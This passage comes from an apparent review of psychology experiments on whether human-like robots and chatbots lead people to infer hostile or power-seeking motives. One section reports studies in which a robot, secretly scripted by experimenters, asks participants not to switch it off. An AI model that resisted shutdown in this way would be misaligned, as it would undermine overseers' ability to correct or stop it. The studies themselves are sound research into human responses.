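| 60 Dutch students, all three types | 1.97 | 2.60 | 4.03 |
| 67 Dutch students, all three types | 2.11 | 2.60 | 4.57 |

Androids received the highest score every time. Ferrari and colleagues report a similar pattern for each of the four statements, including the one about control, but give averages only for the whole scale. These results are good evidence that a very human-like body can increase concern about what robots will do to people.

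Concern was modest. Volunteers who saw a single android gave average scores below 4, the midpoint of the scale, so they tended to disagree that it would do damage. Average scores reached the midpoint only when students rated androids alongside machines that looked nothing like people, a comparison that may have encouraged them to spread out their ratings.

In their first experiment, Ferrari and colleagues also tested whether perceived mind explained the result. Participants rated the robot's capacity to feel experiences such as fear and pain, and how well twenty traits that people consider typical of human nature described it. Two of those traits, "ambitious" and "aggressive", are the closest these experiments come to measuring a power-seeking motive. As the first link of the chain predicts, participants attributed more experience to the android than to the mechanical robot (2.39 against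 1.35) and thought the human traits described it better (2.86 against 2.15).

Participants' judgments of how human the robot looked accounted for the android's higher damage score, but the feeling and human traits they attributed to it did not. When the researchers controlled for the type of robot, participants who perceived more feeling in it did not rate it as significantly more damaging. The researchers also found no sign that the human traits explained the difference.

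Concern rose without a detectable contribution from perceived feelings or human traits, which counts against the projection claim but isn't decisive. The trait score averages "ambitious" with "friendly" and "sympathetic", so it could hide an effect of ambition. The researchers did not report the same test for perceived agency, the capacity to plan and act. And one of their three questions about appearance is whether the robot looks "too much like a human", which is already a complaint. People who dislike androids for any reason would tend to agree with both that question and the damage statements.

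Müller and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether perceived agency raises concern. In their last experiment, students rated the mechanical robots higher than the humanoids for agency (3.44 against 2.99) but lower for expected damage (2.11 against 2.60). If perceived agency were the main source of concern, the mechanical robots should have worried them more. Yet students who saw more agency in androids also expected somewhat more damage from them (a correlation of 0.30, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In the previous experiment, with 60 people, the correlation was only 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. Perceived agency may therefore play a small part, which larger experiments could test.

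### Unease at machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, reached a different conclusion about perceived mind, but they measured unease instead of expected damage. They recruited 120 people at subway stations and dining halls in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and showed them a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a child-like robot. Some saw its human-like face, while others saw it from behind, with only its wiring and electrical parts in view. Participants then rated on a five-point scale how uneasy, unnerved and "creeped out" they felt.

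People who saw Kaspar's face reported an average unease of 1.77, compared with 1.32 for those who saw its wiring. They also thought the robot more capable of feeling pain and fear (1.71 against 1.30), but no better at planning or self-control (1.87 against 2.00). People who thought the robot more capable of feeling were more uneasy, while how capable they thought it was of planning and self-control made no difference. All these scores are near the bottom of the scale, so the face mildly unsettled people and persuaded few of them that Kaspar could feel.

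The next experiment removed the body and had 45 people read about a supercomputer. One group learned only that it was much more powerful than a normal computer, and their unease averaged 1.22. A second group read that it could plan ahead, control itself and carry out actions independently, and they were hardly more uneasy, at 1.36. A third group read that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions, and their unease averaged 3.27.

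A machine would need to plan and act independently to take control, yet readers stayed calm when told that a machine had these abilities. Gray and Wegner conclude that people are happy for machines to do things but not to feel things. On this evidence, unease about a machine is a poor measure of how dangerous people think it is. But the description of the machine's agency also mentioned self-control, which may have reassured some readers.

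Hunger and fear are closely connected with wanting things, so readers might have reasoned that a computer that feels fear would try to protect itself, and been uneasy about that motive. The researchers did not ask about this, but their last experiment suggests another explanation. They described a man to 44 people as normal, as unable to plan, or as unable to feel pain, pleasure or fear. The man without feelings caused the most unease (2.88, against 1.88 for the normal man and 1.98 for the man who could not plan). Since adding feelings to a computer and removing them from a person both increased unease, people may simply be reacting to a mind that does not match their expectations. Suspicion about motives could still contribute, because an unfeeling man may remind people of psychopaths.

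### The uncanny valley as a rival explanation

In 1970, the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. Liking then drops sharply and recovers only when the resemblance is nearly complete. Mori called the drop the uncanny valley. It offers a rival explanation for fear of androids, because a face can disturb people without suggesting any motive.

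*I Can See It in Your Eyes* (Perugia, Paetzel-Prüsmann and colleagues, 2021) describes two theories of why this happens. According to the perceptual mismatch theory, people feel uneasy when features conflict, as when realistic skin covers a face that moves stiffly. According to the categorical ambiguity theory, conflicting features cause unease only when they leave people unsure whether they are looking at a human or a machine. Someone could have either reaction to a wax figure, which cannot move or plan.

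Researchers disagree about how reliable the uncanny valley effect is. A 2015 review that Perugia and colleagues cite found extensive evidence for it in at least some human-like robots. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, a meta-analysis of 49 studies with 3,556 participants, describes earlier findings as inconclusive.

The uncanny valley could explain much of the reaction to photographs of androids. People who find an android's face repellent may agree with any negative statement about it, including that it will soon control humans. The uncanny valley explains the video experiment by Yogeeswaran and colleagues less well. Geminoid's face was the same whether or not the narrator said that robots outperform humans, so if the face alone caused the reaction, the android should have seemed more threatening than NAO in both versions. The uncanny valley could account for the experiment only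 if a strange face disturbs people more when they believe the robot is powerful.

Perceived mind does not fully explain the creepiness of robots either. In *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited*, Laakasuo (2023) showed each of 624 people a picture of a human or of one of four robots. Participants found one robot creepier than two others, although they credited all three with about the same amount of mind. The creepiest robot received a mind score close to the human's. Beliefs about what a robot can do matter as well as its looks. In a related experiment that Laakasuo summarises, viewers found robots more threatening when a narrator described them as autonomous.

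First impressions of androids may also fade, and a photograph or short video captures only the initial reaction. Ferrari and colleagues cite an observation of 24 people who met an earlier Geminoid in person; 45 of their 70 comments included positive feelings. Yogeeswaran and colleagues note from their previous work that people can get used to an android's unfamiliar appearance after a few interactions.

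### When a human-like body has no effect, or the opposite one

The first link in the chain, from a human-like cue to a perceived mind, does not always hold. *Seeing Minds in Others* reports that people saw no more mind in humanoid robots than in mechanical ones, and that perceived mind increased only once the images included human features. If there is such a threshold, a designer could give a robot arms, legs and a head without leading people to see more mind in it.

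Crowell and colleagues found that 99 students ranked adjectives such as "thoughtful" and "considerate" as a better fit for a non-humanoid robot than for a humanoid one. The researchers had expected the students to attribute more human traits to the humanoid, a NAO. They suspect that it seemed like a toy because it was small, much shorter than the other robot.

The ranking method could also explain the result. Students ranked the human-like adjectives in the same list as adjectives that described behaviour, such as "agile" and "energetic", so moving one adjective up pushed others down. If NAO looked more agile, its score for human-like traits would fall even if students thought it just as considerate. The students also marked each adjective true or false on a checklist, where one answer did not restrict another. On that checklist, the robot's appearance made no significant difference to the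 human traits they attributed to it.

The video experiment used the same NAO model, so viewers may have rated it less threatening than the android because it reminded them of a toy, not because it looked less human. Yogeeswaran and colleagues acknowledge that two robots never differ in human-likeness alone, and recommend that future studies control for qualities such as friendliness and repulsion.

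More recent work has used a wider range of robots and asked about cooperation. *Anthropomorphic cueing, social evaluation, and threat in stated willingness to collaborate* (Yan, 2026) reports six studies in which 1,128 Chinese participants imagined working with an AI team member. Human-like cues increased their stated willingness to collaborate in four of the studies, with *d* between 0.36 and 0.68. Three of those four asked participants to imagine either a more human-like or a less human-like partner. In two of those three, the instructions also described the human-like partner as more capable and adaptable, which could explain why participants were more willing to work with it.

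The study of robot bodies gave a different result. Each of 178 participants saw one of twelve robot images, six with high scores for human-likeness and six with low scores. Participants rated how human the robot seemed on a 100-point scale. The more human-like images averaged 64 and the others 33, a very large difference (*d* = 1.86). Yet participants were slightly less willing to collaborate with the human-like robots (3.90 against 4.15 out of 7), though this difference was too small to distinguish from chance. They also rated the human-like robots as less competent (3.70 against 4.16).

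Making a robot seem much more human can therefore have little or no effect on whether people would work with it. The study does not rule out a small effect, because it had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference as small as the one it observed (*d* = −0.21). People may also turn down a robot because they think it would do the job badly, rather than because they fear it.

Yan then looked at uniqueness threat, a form of identity threat in which people worry that human-like machines weaken the distinction between humans and machines. Among participants who scored well above average on this worry, estimated willingness to collaborate was 0.72 points lower for the human-like robots than for the others. Participants who scored well below average showed no clear difference. People who value human uniqueness may reject human-like machines because they feel threatened, but these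 results don't establish that.

Yan warns against this conclusion because participants answered the questions about human uniqueness after they had seen the robot and said whether they would work with it. Concern about uniqueness may have made them reluctant, but an unsettling image may equally have caused the concern. Participants who had just turned a robot down may also have found it easier to agree that such robots are a threat. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to measure the concern before showing the robot, or change it experimentally.

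## Experiments that measure the motives people infer

Threat ratings don't measure what people think androids want, so some researchers have asked about intentions directly. Much of the evidence comes from consumer research, because companies want to know whether customers will blame a machine for a bad price or credit it for a good one.

### Selfish and generous offers

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2023), in *Bad News?*, compared how people responded to the same offer from an AI agent and from a human. Some offers were better than the customer expected and others were worse. Garvey and colleagues give the example of an Uber passenger whose trip back from downtown costs three times as much as the trip there. People were more likely to accept a disappointing offer, and were more satisfied, when it came from an AI agent. When the offer was surprisingly good, they responded better to a human.

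The researchers traced both results to the intentions people inferred. Customers tend to think a person who overcharges them is selfish and a person who gives them a bargain is kind. They inferred less selfishness and less kindness when an AI agent did the same things. Kim and Duhachek, in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Behavior*, link such findings to a common belief that AI systems exist to serve people and have no goals of their own. People seem, by default, to attribute weaker motives to a machine than to a person.

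People responded better to a good offer from a service robot with a human body structure and facial features than to one from a more machine-like agent, because they thought the human-like robot had stronger intentions in making the offer. Garvey and colleagues conclude that making an AI agent more human-like strengthens the intentions people perceive in it. They advise companies to choose an agent's appearance according to the news it has to deliver.

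If they are right, a human-like appearance makes people more likely to infer some motive, and the agent's behaviour determines which one. A hotel robot with a face would seem kinder than a check-in terminal when it upgrades a guest's room, and greedier when it adds a surprise fee. The projection claim requires, more specifically, that people tend to infer a drive for dominance even when the machine has done nothing domineering.

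The evidence that human-like AI seems kinder is stronger than the evidence that it seems more selfish. Kim, Usman and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in Marketing and Consumer Behavior Research*, summarise two findings on bad experiences. Choi and colleagues found that customers were most dissatisfied with a service failure when a humanoid robot caused it, and Crolic and colleagues found that angry customers were less satisfied when a chatbot was more human-like. But a clumsy waiter can annoy customers without seeming selfish, so dissatisfaction is weak evidence of a perceived motive.

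Studies comparing reactions to machines and humans also have conflicting results about bad news. According to Kim and colleagues, Yu and colleagues found that people judged a service less harshly when a robot turned down their request than when a human did, which fits the result for disappointing offers. Yalcin and colleagues found that people reacted less positively to a favourable decision from an algorithm than to one from a human, but the difference shrank when the decision was unfavourable. People may therefore be more consistent in giving machines less credit for generosity than in excusing their selfishness.

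Descriptions of how a system works can have a similar effect to its appearance. In an experiment that Kim and Duhachek summarise, health messages from an AI system were more persuasive when they explained how to do something, such as apply sunscreen, than when they explained why it mattered. The researchers suggested that people think a machine can't understand the reasons for human actions. Messages about reasons became more persuasive when participants read that the system used a neural network resembling the human brain. These participants apparently thought the system was better able to understand purposes, which is different from thinking it had purposes of its own.

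### Expecting greed in a game

Economic games measure expectations of greed through what people do with money. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, who can return some of it or keep it all. Someone who expects the other player to be greedy should send little.

In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, participants played a game in which they sent money to bots represented by different images. They sent more than half of their money on average, a larger share than people usually send to other humans, and they tended to send more when the images were more human-like. A bot with an uncanny image was the exception to both findings. Participants also sent more to bots they thought had more agency, and differences in perceived agency accounted for about 65 per cent of the variation in the amounts.

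If seeing more of a mind in a machine led people to expect greed, we would expect the opposite results. Participants may have sent bots large amounts because people dislike betrayal by a person more than a loss to a machine, but that would not explain why they sent more to human-like bots. A better reason to interpret the results cautiously is that a bot has no obvious use for cash, so participants might trust it with money and still worry about giving it control of a power station.

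How a machine behaves can matter more than the fact that it is a machine. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played a cooperation game with agents built on large language models, some of which acted fairly and some selfishly. Participants then estimated how often other people in the study had cooperated, earning a bonus for correct estimates. Those who had played with selfish agents generally expected others to defect, while those who had played with fair agents expected more cooperation than people who had played with humans did.

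Participants attributed experience, agency and intelligence to the fair agents, and rated them as more trustworthy and likeable than humans. This suggests that people can perceive a mind in an AI agent without assuming its motives are bad.

### How feeling powerless changes perceived risk

Kim and McGill (2011), in *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine?*, proposed that how dangerous a human-like object seems to someone depends partly on how powerful that person feels. When people see an object as human, they expect from it what they expect from other people. Someone used to getting their way expects to get it with the object too, while someone used to being overruled expects the object to prevail.

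In the first experiment, 61 students wrote about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. They then looked at a picture of a slot machine in what they thought was an unrelated study. One version had three small bars that resembled two eyes and a mouth, and the other had a single bar across the top. The students rated how risky the game seemed, how likely they were to win and how big a prize they expected, and the researchers combined these ratings into a risk score. The students also rated how willing they were to play.

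In the second experiment, 84 students did the same writing task and then read about skin cancer. One text compared skin cancers to a crime family whose members range from petty thieves to killers, while the other gave the same medical facts in ordinary language. This time the students rated how serious the disease was and how well they could resist it or fight it off.

| Average rating | Felt powerful: human-like version | Felt powerful: plain version | Felt powerless: human-like version | Felt powerless: plain version |
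|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the slot machine (out of 7) | 4.53 | 5.02 | 5.41 | 4.81 |
| Willingness to play (out of 7) | 4.13 | 2.27 | 2.71 | 3.71 |
| Risk of skin cancer (out of 9) | 6.08 | 7.00 | 7.45 | 6.59 |
| Control over skin cancer (out of 7) | 4.56 | 3.71 | 3.75 | 4.37 |

Students who felt powerless saw more risk in the human-like versions, and students who felt powerful saw less. These effects almost cancel out: assuming equal group sizes, the average risk rating for skin cancer was 6.77 with the crime-family text and 6.80 with the plain one. A researcher who ignored feelings of power would have concluded that human-like language made no difference. There could be a similar split in some experiments that find no effect of human-likeness on perceived threat.

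The crime-family text is especially relevant to the projection claim because it gave the disease a hostile motive. Students who read it agreed more that the disease seemed to have intentions and free will (4.95 out of 7, against 3.80). Yet students who felt powerful considered the disease less dangerous when it was described this way than when it was described plainly. Whether a hostile motive frightens people may therefore depend on whether they think they can handle whoever has it. This finding concerns the last link in the four-step chain, from attributed motive to concern.

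Kim and McGill attribute these results to power changing how much control people think they have. The crime-family text raised control ratings among students who felt powerful and lowered them among students who felt powerless, which fits this explanation. When the researchers took perceived control into account statistically, the combined effect of power and human-likeness on risk ratings shrank by about a third. But the students rated risk before control, so some may have adjusted their control ratings to match their risk ratings.

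Both experiments were small, with roughly 15 to 20 students for each combination of writing task and version. Both give fairly strong evidence that power changes the effect of human-likeness, but some of the separate comparisons are weaker. Chance alone could produce a difference as large as either of the two for skin cancer risk in about 6 to 8 experiments out of 100, above the usual cutoff of 5.

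Responses to the plain versions also account for part of the pattern. Students who felt powerful were much less willing to play the plain slot machine than students who felt powerless (2.27 versus 3.71), which Kim and McGill had not predicted. They speculate that people with little power over others feel more at ease among objects. If so, removing the face from an AI system might reassure people who feel powerless and make people who feel powerful less comfortable.

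In the third experiment, Kim and McGill tested whether good or bad results change how human a machine seems. After the same writing task, 79 students played ten rounds on a slot machine with an ambiguous design. The researchers had fixed the game so that half the students won seven rounds and a chocolate bar, and the other half lost seven rounds. The students then rated on a nine-point scale whether their machine had looked more like the version with a face or the one without.

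People who felt powerful remembered the machine as more human-like after winning (6.55) than after losing (4.62). People who felt powerless remembered it as more human-like after losing (6.00) than after winning (5.21), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Kim and McGill suggest that people see a machine as human-like when it treats them as they expect other people to.

The experiment shows that events can change how human a machine seems. But its clear result involved winning, so the experiment is only weak evidence that fear makes machines seem more human.

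If this explanation holds for AI, human-like features should alarm people who feel they have no say over the technology and reassure people who feel in charge of it. A chief executive might find a talking assistant easier to manage than a silent program, while a temporary worker in the same company might find it more menacing. Kim and McGill did not test AI systems, and a slot machine cannot escape anyone's control. They also didn't ask what students thought the slot machine wanted.

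### Telling users what a chatbot wants

Researchers can also tell people what motives a machine has and see whether they believe it. Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes did this in 2023 with a chatbot for mental health support. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that they randomly divided 310 people into three groups. One group was told that the chatbot had no motives, a second that it cared about their wellbeing, and a third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive them. Everyone then talked to a chatbot for about half an hour.

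In each group, half the participants used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. The other half used a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that replies by following simple rules. The researchers' statements about motives did not change how either program worked.

| What participants heard | Share who believed it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot cares about you | 88% |
| The chatbot has no motives | 79% |
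| The chatbot will try to deceive you | 44% |

Most people believed the researchers' statement that the chatbot was caring, but fewer than half believed the warning that it was manipulative. If people were quick to see sinister motives in anything that talks like a human, we would expect the warning to be the easiest of the three statements to believe. Liu suggests that the warning instead made participants generally suspicious, so they formed their own opinions. They may also have doubted that researchers would give them a malicious chatbot for mental health support.

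The statements had a greater effect on people who used the GPT-3 chatbot than on those who used ELIZA. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, Pataranutaporn describes GPT-3 as more sophisticated and more human-like in its behaviour. Garvey and colleagues found a similar pattern with offers, where a human-like agent made the perceived motive stronger. But the comparison between chatbots can't separate the effect of human-likeness from that of capability, because GPT-3 is also far more capable than ELIZA and people may find it easier to believe that a capable program is caring or deceitful.

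Beliefs about the chatbot also affected the conversations. Participants who thought it was caring wrote to it more positively, and its replies became more positive too. The reverse happened among those who thought it was manipulative. According to MIT News, the difference grew as the conversation went on. A user who expects hostility may therefore get replies that seem to confirm it, because the chatbot responds to the user's tone.

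People also infer motives from a chatbot's behaviour when nobody has told them what to think. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes people's reactions to a human-like chatbot called Day. One man was startled when Day resisted him, because he expected a tool to be subservient. One participant was pleased that Day remembered earlier conversations, while another found it unsettling. These accounts show what can make a chatbot seem to have a will of its own, but not how often users conclude that it has one or whether they think it wants power.

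### Robots that seem dominant

The projection claim is about power, which is a different motive from selfishness, kindness or deceit. Two searches of arXiv, an online archive of research papers, for studies of perceived dominance, power and survival motives found no experiment that varied human-likeness and measured whether people thought a machine wanted power. Searches of arXiv and the medical database PubMed for studies about switching robots off also found none. Such an experiment may exist, because none of these searches covered perceived greed, robot faces or robot voices.

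The most closely related studies measure how people respond to a robot that behaves dominantly. In *Safe Spot* (2024), people walked towards a four-legged robot or crossed its path while it behaved either dominantly or submissively. They rated the submissive robot as slightly safer (3.5 against 3.2), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Of 21 participants, 11 had a more negative impression of the dominant robot, and only three described it less negatively than the submissive one.

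Some participants called the dominant robot intimidating, scary or threatening. One found it rude and another found it arrogant, which are judgements of character. A four-legged robot can therefore seem dominant without a human face or body. But the researchers had built dominance into the robot's behaviour, so these impressions are not evidence that people project dominance onto machines that do nothing to suggest it.

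*A Review of Personality in Human Robot Interactions* (2020) cites Johal and colleagues, who found that people perceive dominant robots as more authoritative, and Yamashita and colleagues, who found that people thought robots had a more likeable and less dominant personality when they felt natural to the touch. If a natural feel counts as a human-like cue, the second finding is contrary to what the projection claim would predict.

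Neither finding shows whether people think a dominant robot wants power. A driver may find a satellite navigation system domineering when it curtly says "turn left" and still reject the idea that it has ambitions. Even a person who thinks a robot enjoys giving orders may not expect it to seek control over anything beyond its current task.

### Robots that object to being switched off

A robot that asks people not to switch it off gives them an obvious reason to infer that it wants to survive. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) tested how people respond to this request. Each of the 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a robot, making a weekly schedule and playing a question-and-answer game. They thought they were helping to test a new algorithm, but an experimenter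 was secretly controlling the session from another room.

A robot behaved socially with some participants, for example by telling stories about its experiences and preferences, and kept strictly to the task with others. At the end, all participants could choose whether to switch it off. The robot either objected or stayed silent.

People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected to being switched off. The researchers had expected the objection to make the robot seem like a living agent with its own desires, and to make switching it off feel wrong. On that account, people who infer that the robot wants to survive respond with sympathy. Someone who feared that desire would have had a good reason to switch the robot off at once.

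People hesitated longest when a strictly functional robot objected, whereas the researchers had expected them to hesitate longest when the robot had behaved socially beforehand. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of a task-focused machine. A plea can evidently affect people even when the robot has not acted in a human-like way beforehand, although a long pause might reflect surprise as much as belief in a motive.

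People can be reluctant to switch off a robot even when it doesn't object. Horstmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Bartneck and colleagues, in which people hesitated three times as long before switching off a robot that had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during a game. If people thought intelligence came with a desire for power, we might expect them to switch off the intelligent robot sooner. But the robot was helping them play, so its conduct gave them little reason to worry.

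People's existing attitudes also affect how they respond to a robot. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people interpret a robot's shutdown, describes an experiment by Őrsi and colleagues in which a robot asked people not to turn it off. Participants with positive attitudes towards robots were more likely to comply than those with negative attitudes. The same request can produce opposite responses, as the same slot machine did in Kim and McGill's experiment.

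Whether people switch off a robot is also a poor measure of what they think it wants. They might leave it on out of politeness, curiosity or fear of breaking it, or switch it off because the session is over. Even a participant who believes the robot wants to survive may think it can only ask to be left on.

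## Experiments on human-like conversation

Most people who use AI today type to a chatbot rather than interact with a robot. If Melanie Mitchell is right that effective language creates the illusion of a survival instinct, how a chatbot talks should matter more than a face or a body. Researchers can test part of this idea by using the same language model and changing only how it talks. Under the projection claim, warmer and more fluent talk should make people more suspicious of what the system wants.

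### Chatbots in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest tests. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries spent about four minutes chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o on everyday topics such as food. About 68 per cent rated it as human-like, and 75 per cent as conscious. The average human-likeness rating, on a five-point scale, was 3.98 across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria, and 3.29 across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States.

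Participants also explained in their own words what had made the chatbot seem human or not. They mentioned the flow of the conversation (32 per cent), how well it understood their perspective (24 per cent) and how fast it replied (23 per cent). Fewer than one in 200 mentioned consciousness, so hardly anyone brings it up unprompted, although many people will evidently agree that a chatbot is conscious if a questionnaire suggests it.

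In the second study, 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States each talked to one of four versions of the chatbot, which differed in presentation and sociability. With human-like presentation, the chatbot had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. With machine-like presentation, it had a robot emoji and a quick, neutral delivery. The sociable versions expressed warmth and empathy, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to facts and tasks.

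People rated the version with both sets of human-like features 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither (*d* of about 0.3). Either set alone raised the rating by about 0.2. Ratings of personality, feelings and empathy rose too, but ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not detectably change.

In a trust game, participants entrusted almost the same number of points to the most and least human-like versions of the chatbot, and the groups were large enough to rule out a small difference (*d* of 0.2). However, participants wrote more messages to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25). Human-like design also did not change how much people thought the chatbot shared their goals. This rating was the closest the experiment came to measuring beliefs about motives, and it should have fallen if human-like talk made people suspect a hidden agenda.

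Results differed between countries. According to the paper's abstract, human-like design raised anthropomorphism in all of them, but for the most human-like version the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the United States. Among Brazilian participants, human-like design increased reported trust, willingness to use the chatbot again and the sense that it was a friend. Among Japanese participants, human-like presentation without the added warmth reduced all three. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory.

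The researchers suggest that the human touches may have struck Japanese users as performative or manipulative. Seeing the chatbot as manipulative would mean attributing a motive to it, but the researchers didn't ask about this. Even the most human-like version did not seem detectably more human to Japanese participants, so it is hard to attribute the loss of trust to a belief that the chatbot had a mind.

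### Warmth, competence and empathy

The sociable chatbot was warm, empathetic and curious all at once, so the experiment can't show which quality mattered. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied four qualities separately in a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. Their 115 participants, whose average age was 21, each had 18 exchanges with it about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships.

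For 58 participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show low, medium or high warmth and competence. For the other 57, they varied affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings) and cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks and feels). The table shows how much ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the lowest and highest levels.

| Quality varied | Change in perceived human-likeness | Change in trust |
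|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | No clear effect | +2.31 |
| Affective empathy | +0.49 | No clear effect |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.37 | +0.50 |

Warmth increased the chatbot's perceived human-likeness the most, and competence increased people's trust in it the most. Most of the gains came between the low and medium levels. Human-likeness ratings also depended on the topic. In the warmth and competence group, they were 4.09 among participants who discussed relationships or healthy living and 3.32 among those who discussed biology or history.

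How human a chatbot seems only roughly predicts which mental capacities people think it has. Warmth raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's ability to share feelings by 1.68 points and of its ability to understand others by 1.33. Competence raised the same two ratings by 0.45 and 1.02, although it did not make the chatbot seem more human.

Warmth increased trust and reduced frustration, whereas suspicion of hidden motives should have reduced trust and increased frustration. But competence also had a large effect on trust, which suggests that participants took "trust" to mean mainly that the answers were reliable. A student can rely on a chatbot for the dates of the American Civil War and still wonder about its motives.

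Kadambi and colleagues also report that the chatbot seemed less human when it was very friendly but not competent, and they connect this with concerns about flattery. A person who sees friendliness as flattery has begun to suspect a motive. However, their statistical test found no reliable combined effect of warmth and competence on human-likeness.

### A counsellor with a photograph or a robot avatar

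In *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?*, Jang, Lee and Song (2026) tested whether the effect of an AI counsellor's words depends on how it looks. They gave 193 South Korean students a short text session with a counsellor called Cure. Each student was randomly assigned to see either a photograph of a woman or a faceless robotic device beside Cure's messages. The researchers wrote all of these messages in advance, and the students chose from prepared replies.

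The researchers also varied how much Cure disclosed about itself. In one version, it gave plain facts about problems such as academic stress. In the low-disclosure version, it presented the same material as a painful experience that someone had shared with it during counselling. In the high-disclosure version, it described the experience and the hurt feelings as its own. The table gives average ratings out of 7, adjusted for what students already believed about the minds of AI counsellors.

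| Cure's disclosure | Intimacy: robot image | Intimacy: photograph | Anthropomorphism: robot image | Anthropomorphism: photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.25 | 2.90 | 3.13 | 2.65 |
| Low | 4.21 | 3.35 | 4.24 | 3.28 |
| High | 3.45 | 4.11 | 3.26 | 3.34 |

Students felt closest to the machine-like counsellor when it disclosed a little, and closest to the human-like one when it disclosed a lot. They gave the machine-like counsellor higher scores for anthropomorphism overall, but the difference was clear only at low disclosure, where it was about a point.

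The surprising result depends heavily on one group of 31 students. The researchers had removed another 21 responses from that group because an unusual number had arrived within a short period and differed systematically from the rest. The questionnaire may also have contributed. Students rated whether Cure seemed fake or natural, and a stock photograph of a woman attached to a self-described AI may well seem fake. They also rated the human-like counsellor as less authentic (3.40 against 3.86).

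The machine-like counsellor lost its gain in intimacy at high disclosure, which Jang and colleagues attribute to people's expectation that machines do not feel. Gray and Wegner proposed the same explanation for the unease their computer caused. The scripts did convey a capacity to feel, since 41 adults who read all three kinds in a supplementary study attributed more experience to Cure as the disclosure deepened (3.24, then 3.78, then 4.34).

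A simpler explanation is that students may have liked the machine-like counsellor less because it was plainly making something up. An AI counsellor could truthfully repeat what a client had told it, but it could not have lived through a student's humiliation. The researchers did not measure perceived deception, eeriness or discomfort, and they recommend that future studies do so. Their trust questions were about Cure's counselling ability, so a low score does not mean that students doubted its intentions.

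### From brief exposure to a month of conversation

Even a short look at a chatbot's replies can change how much of a mind people see in it. Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone (2026) studied this effect in four experiments, reported in *Attributing Mind to Large Language Models* and summarised by one of the researchers in QOSHE's *When Chatbots Can Start to Seem Like They Have Minds* (2026). Some participants read sample replies from systems such as ChatGPT, LLaMA and Claude, while others chatted with a system themselves. Exposure increased the agency people attributed to chatbots and, in some of the experiments, the capacity for experience as well.

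Reading samples sometimes had a larger effect than chatting. According to QOSHE, this is probably because many people who chatted asked plain factual questions, as they would with a search engine, while the samples showed humour, creativity and unusual reasoning. A chatbot is about equally fluent in both cases, so fluency alone cannot explain the difference.

*Large language models have divergent effects*, an earlier paper by the same researchers (Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone, 2024), concluded that anthropomorphising language models makes people's minds seem less unique. This is relevant to identity threat because someone could find it unwelcome without expecting the models to do anything harmful.

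In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for much longer. They adjusted the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 model to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences of its own and tried to build a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for a short conversation every weekday over four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

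After the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions rated how conscious AI seems 11 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than people who had used the colder ones. Their belief that AI really is conscious and can feel was 5 points higher, although most participants still rejected that idea. Among people who had only one conversation, the researchers found no such difference in belief a month later.

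This does not contradict the finding on brief exposure. Jacobs and colleagues tested whether seeing a chatbot's replies changes people's minds at all, while Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones. A brief impression may also fade within weeks.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot also moved people 14 points from seeing it as a tool towards seeing it as a friend. They liked it 5 points more than the cold versions. Perceived consciousness and liking rose together, the opposite of what we would expect from the projection claim. The warmest version was less popular than a moderately warm one. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, and suggest that excessive emotion or claims of lived experience put people off. Some users may have thought the chatbot wanted something from them, but the experiment did not measure that.

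### Warmth as a sign of mind and of good intentions

A friendly manner may make an AI seem more like it has a mind and also make people less suspicious of it. Psychologists who study how people judge one another distinguish warmth (friendliness and good intentions) from competence (the ability to carry out intentions). Kadambi and colleagues explain that people tend to see groups they consider low in both as less than fully human. Warmth is therefore part of what makes someone seem human, and it also suggests that they mean well.

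*The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* describes conversation as one of the clearest signs of a mind, even for infants, and gives the example of an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an actor talk with a furry box that answered in beeps. Word choice also matters. According to a review, *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*, admissions such as "I might be wrong" and an emotional tone make people more likely to see a system as conscious. A chatbot that says "I might be wrong, but I'm worried you'll miss your deadline" combines the two, but its admission also sounds honest and its worry sounds kind. The user therefore has more reason to think both that the chatbot has a mind and that its motives are good.

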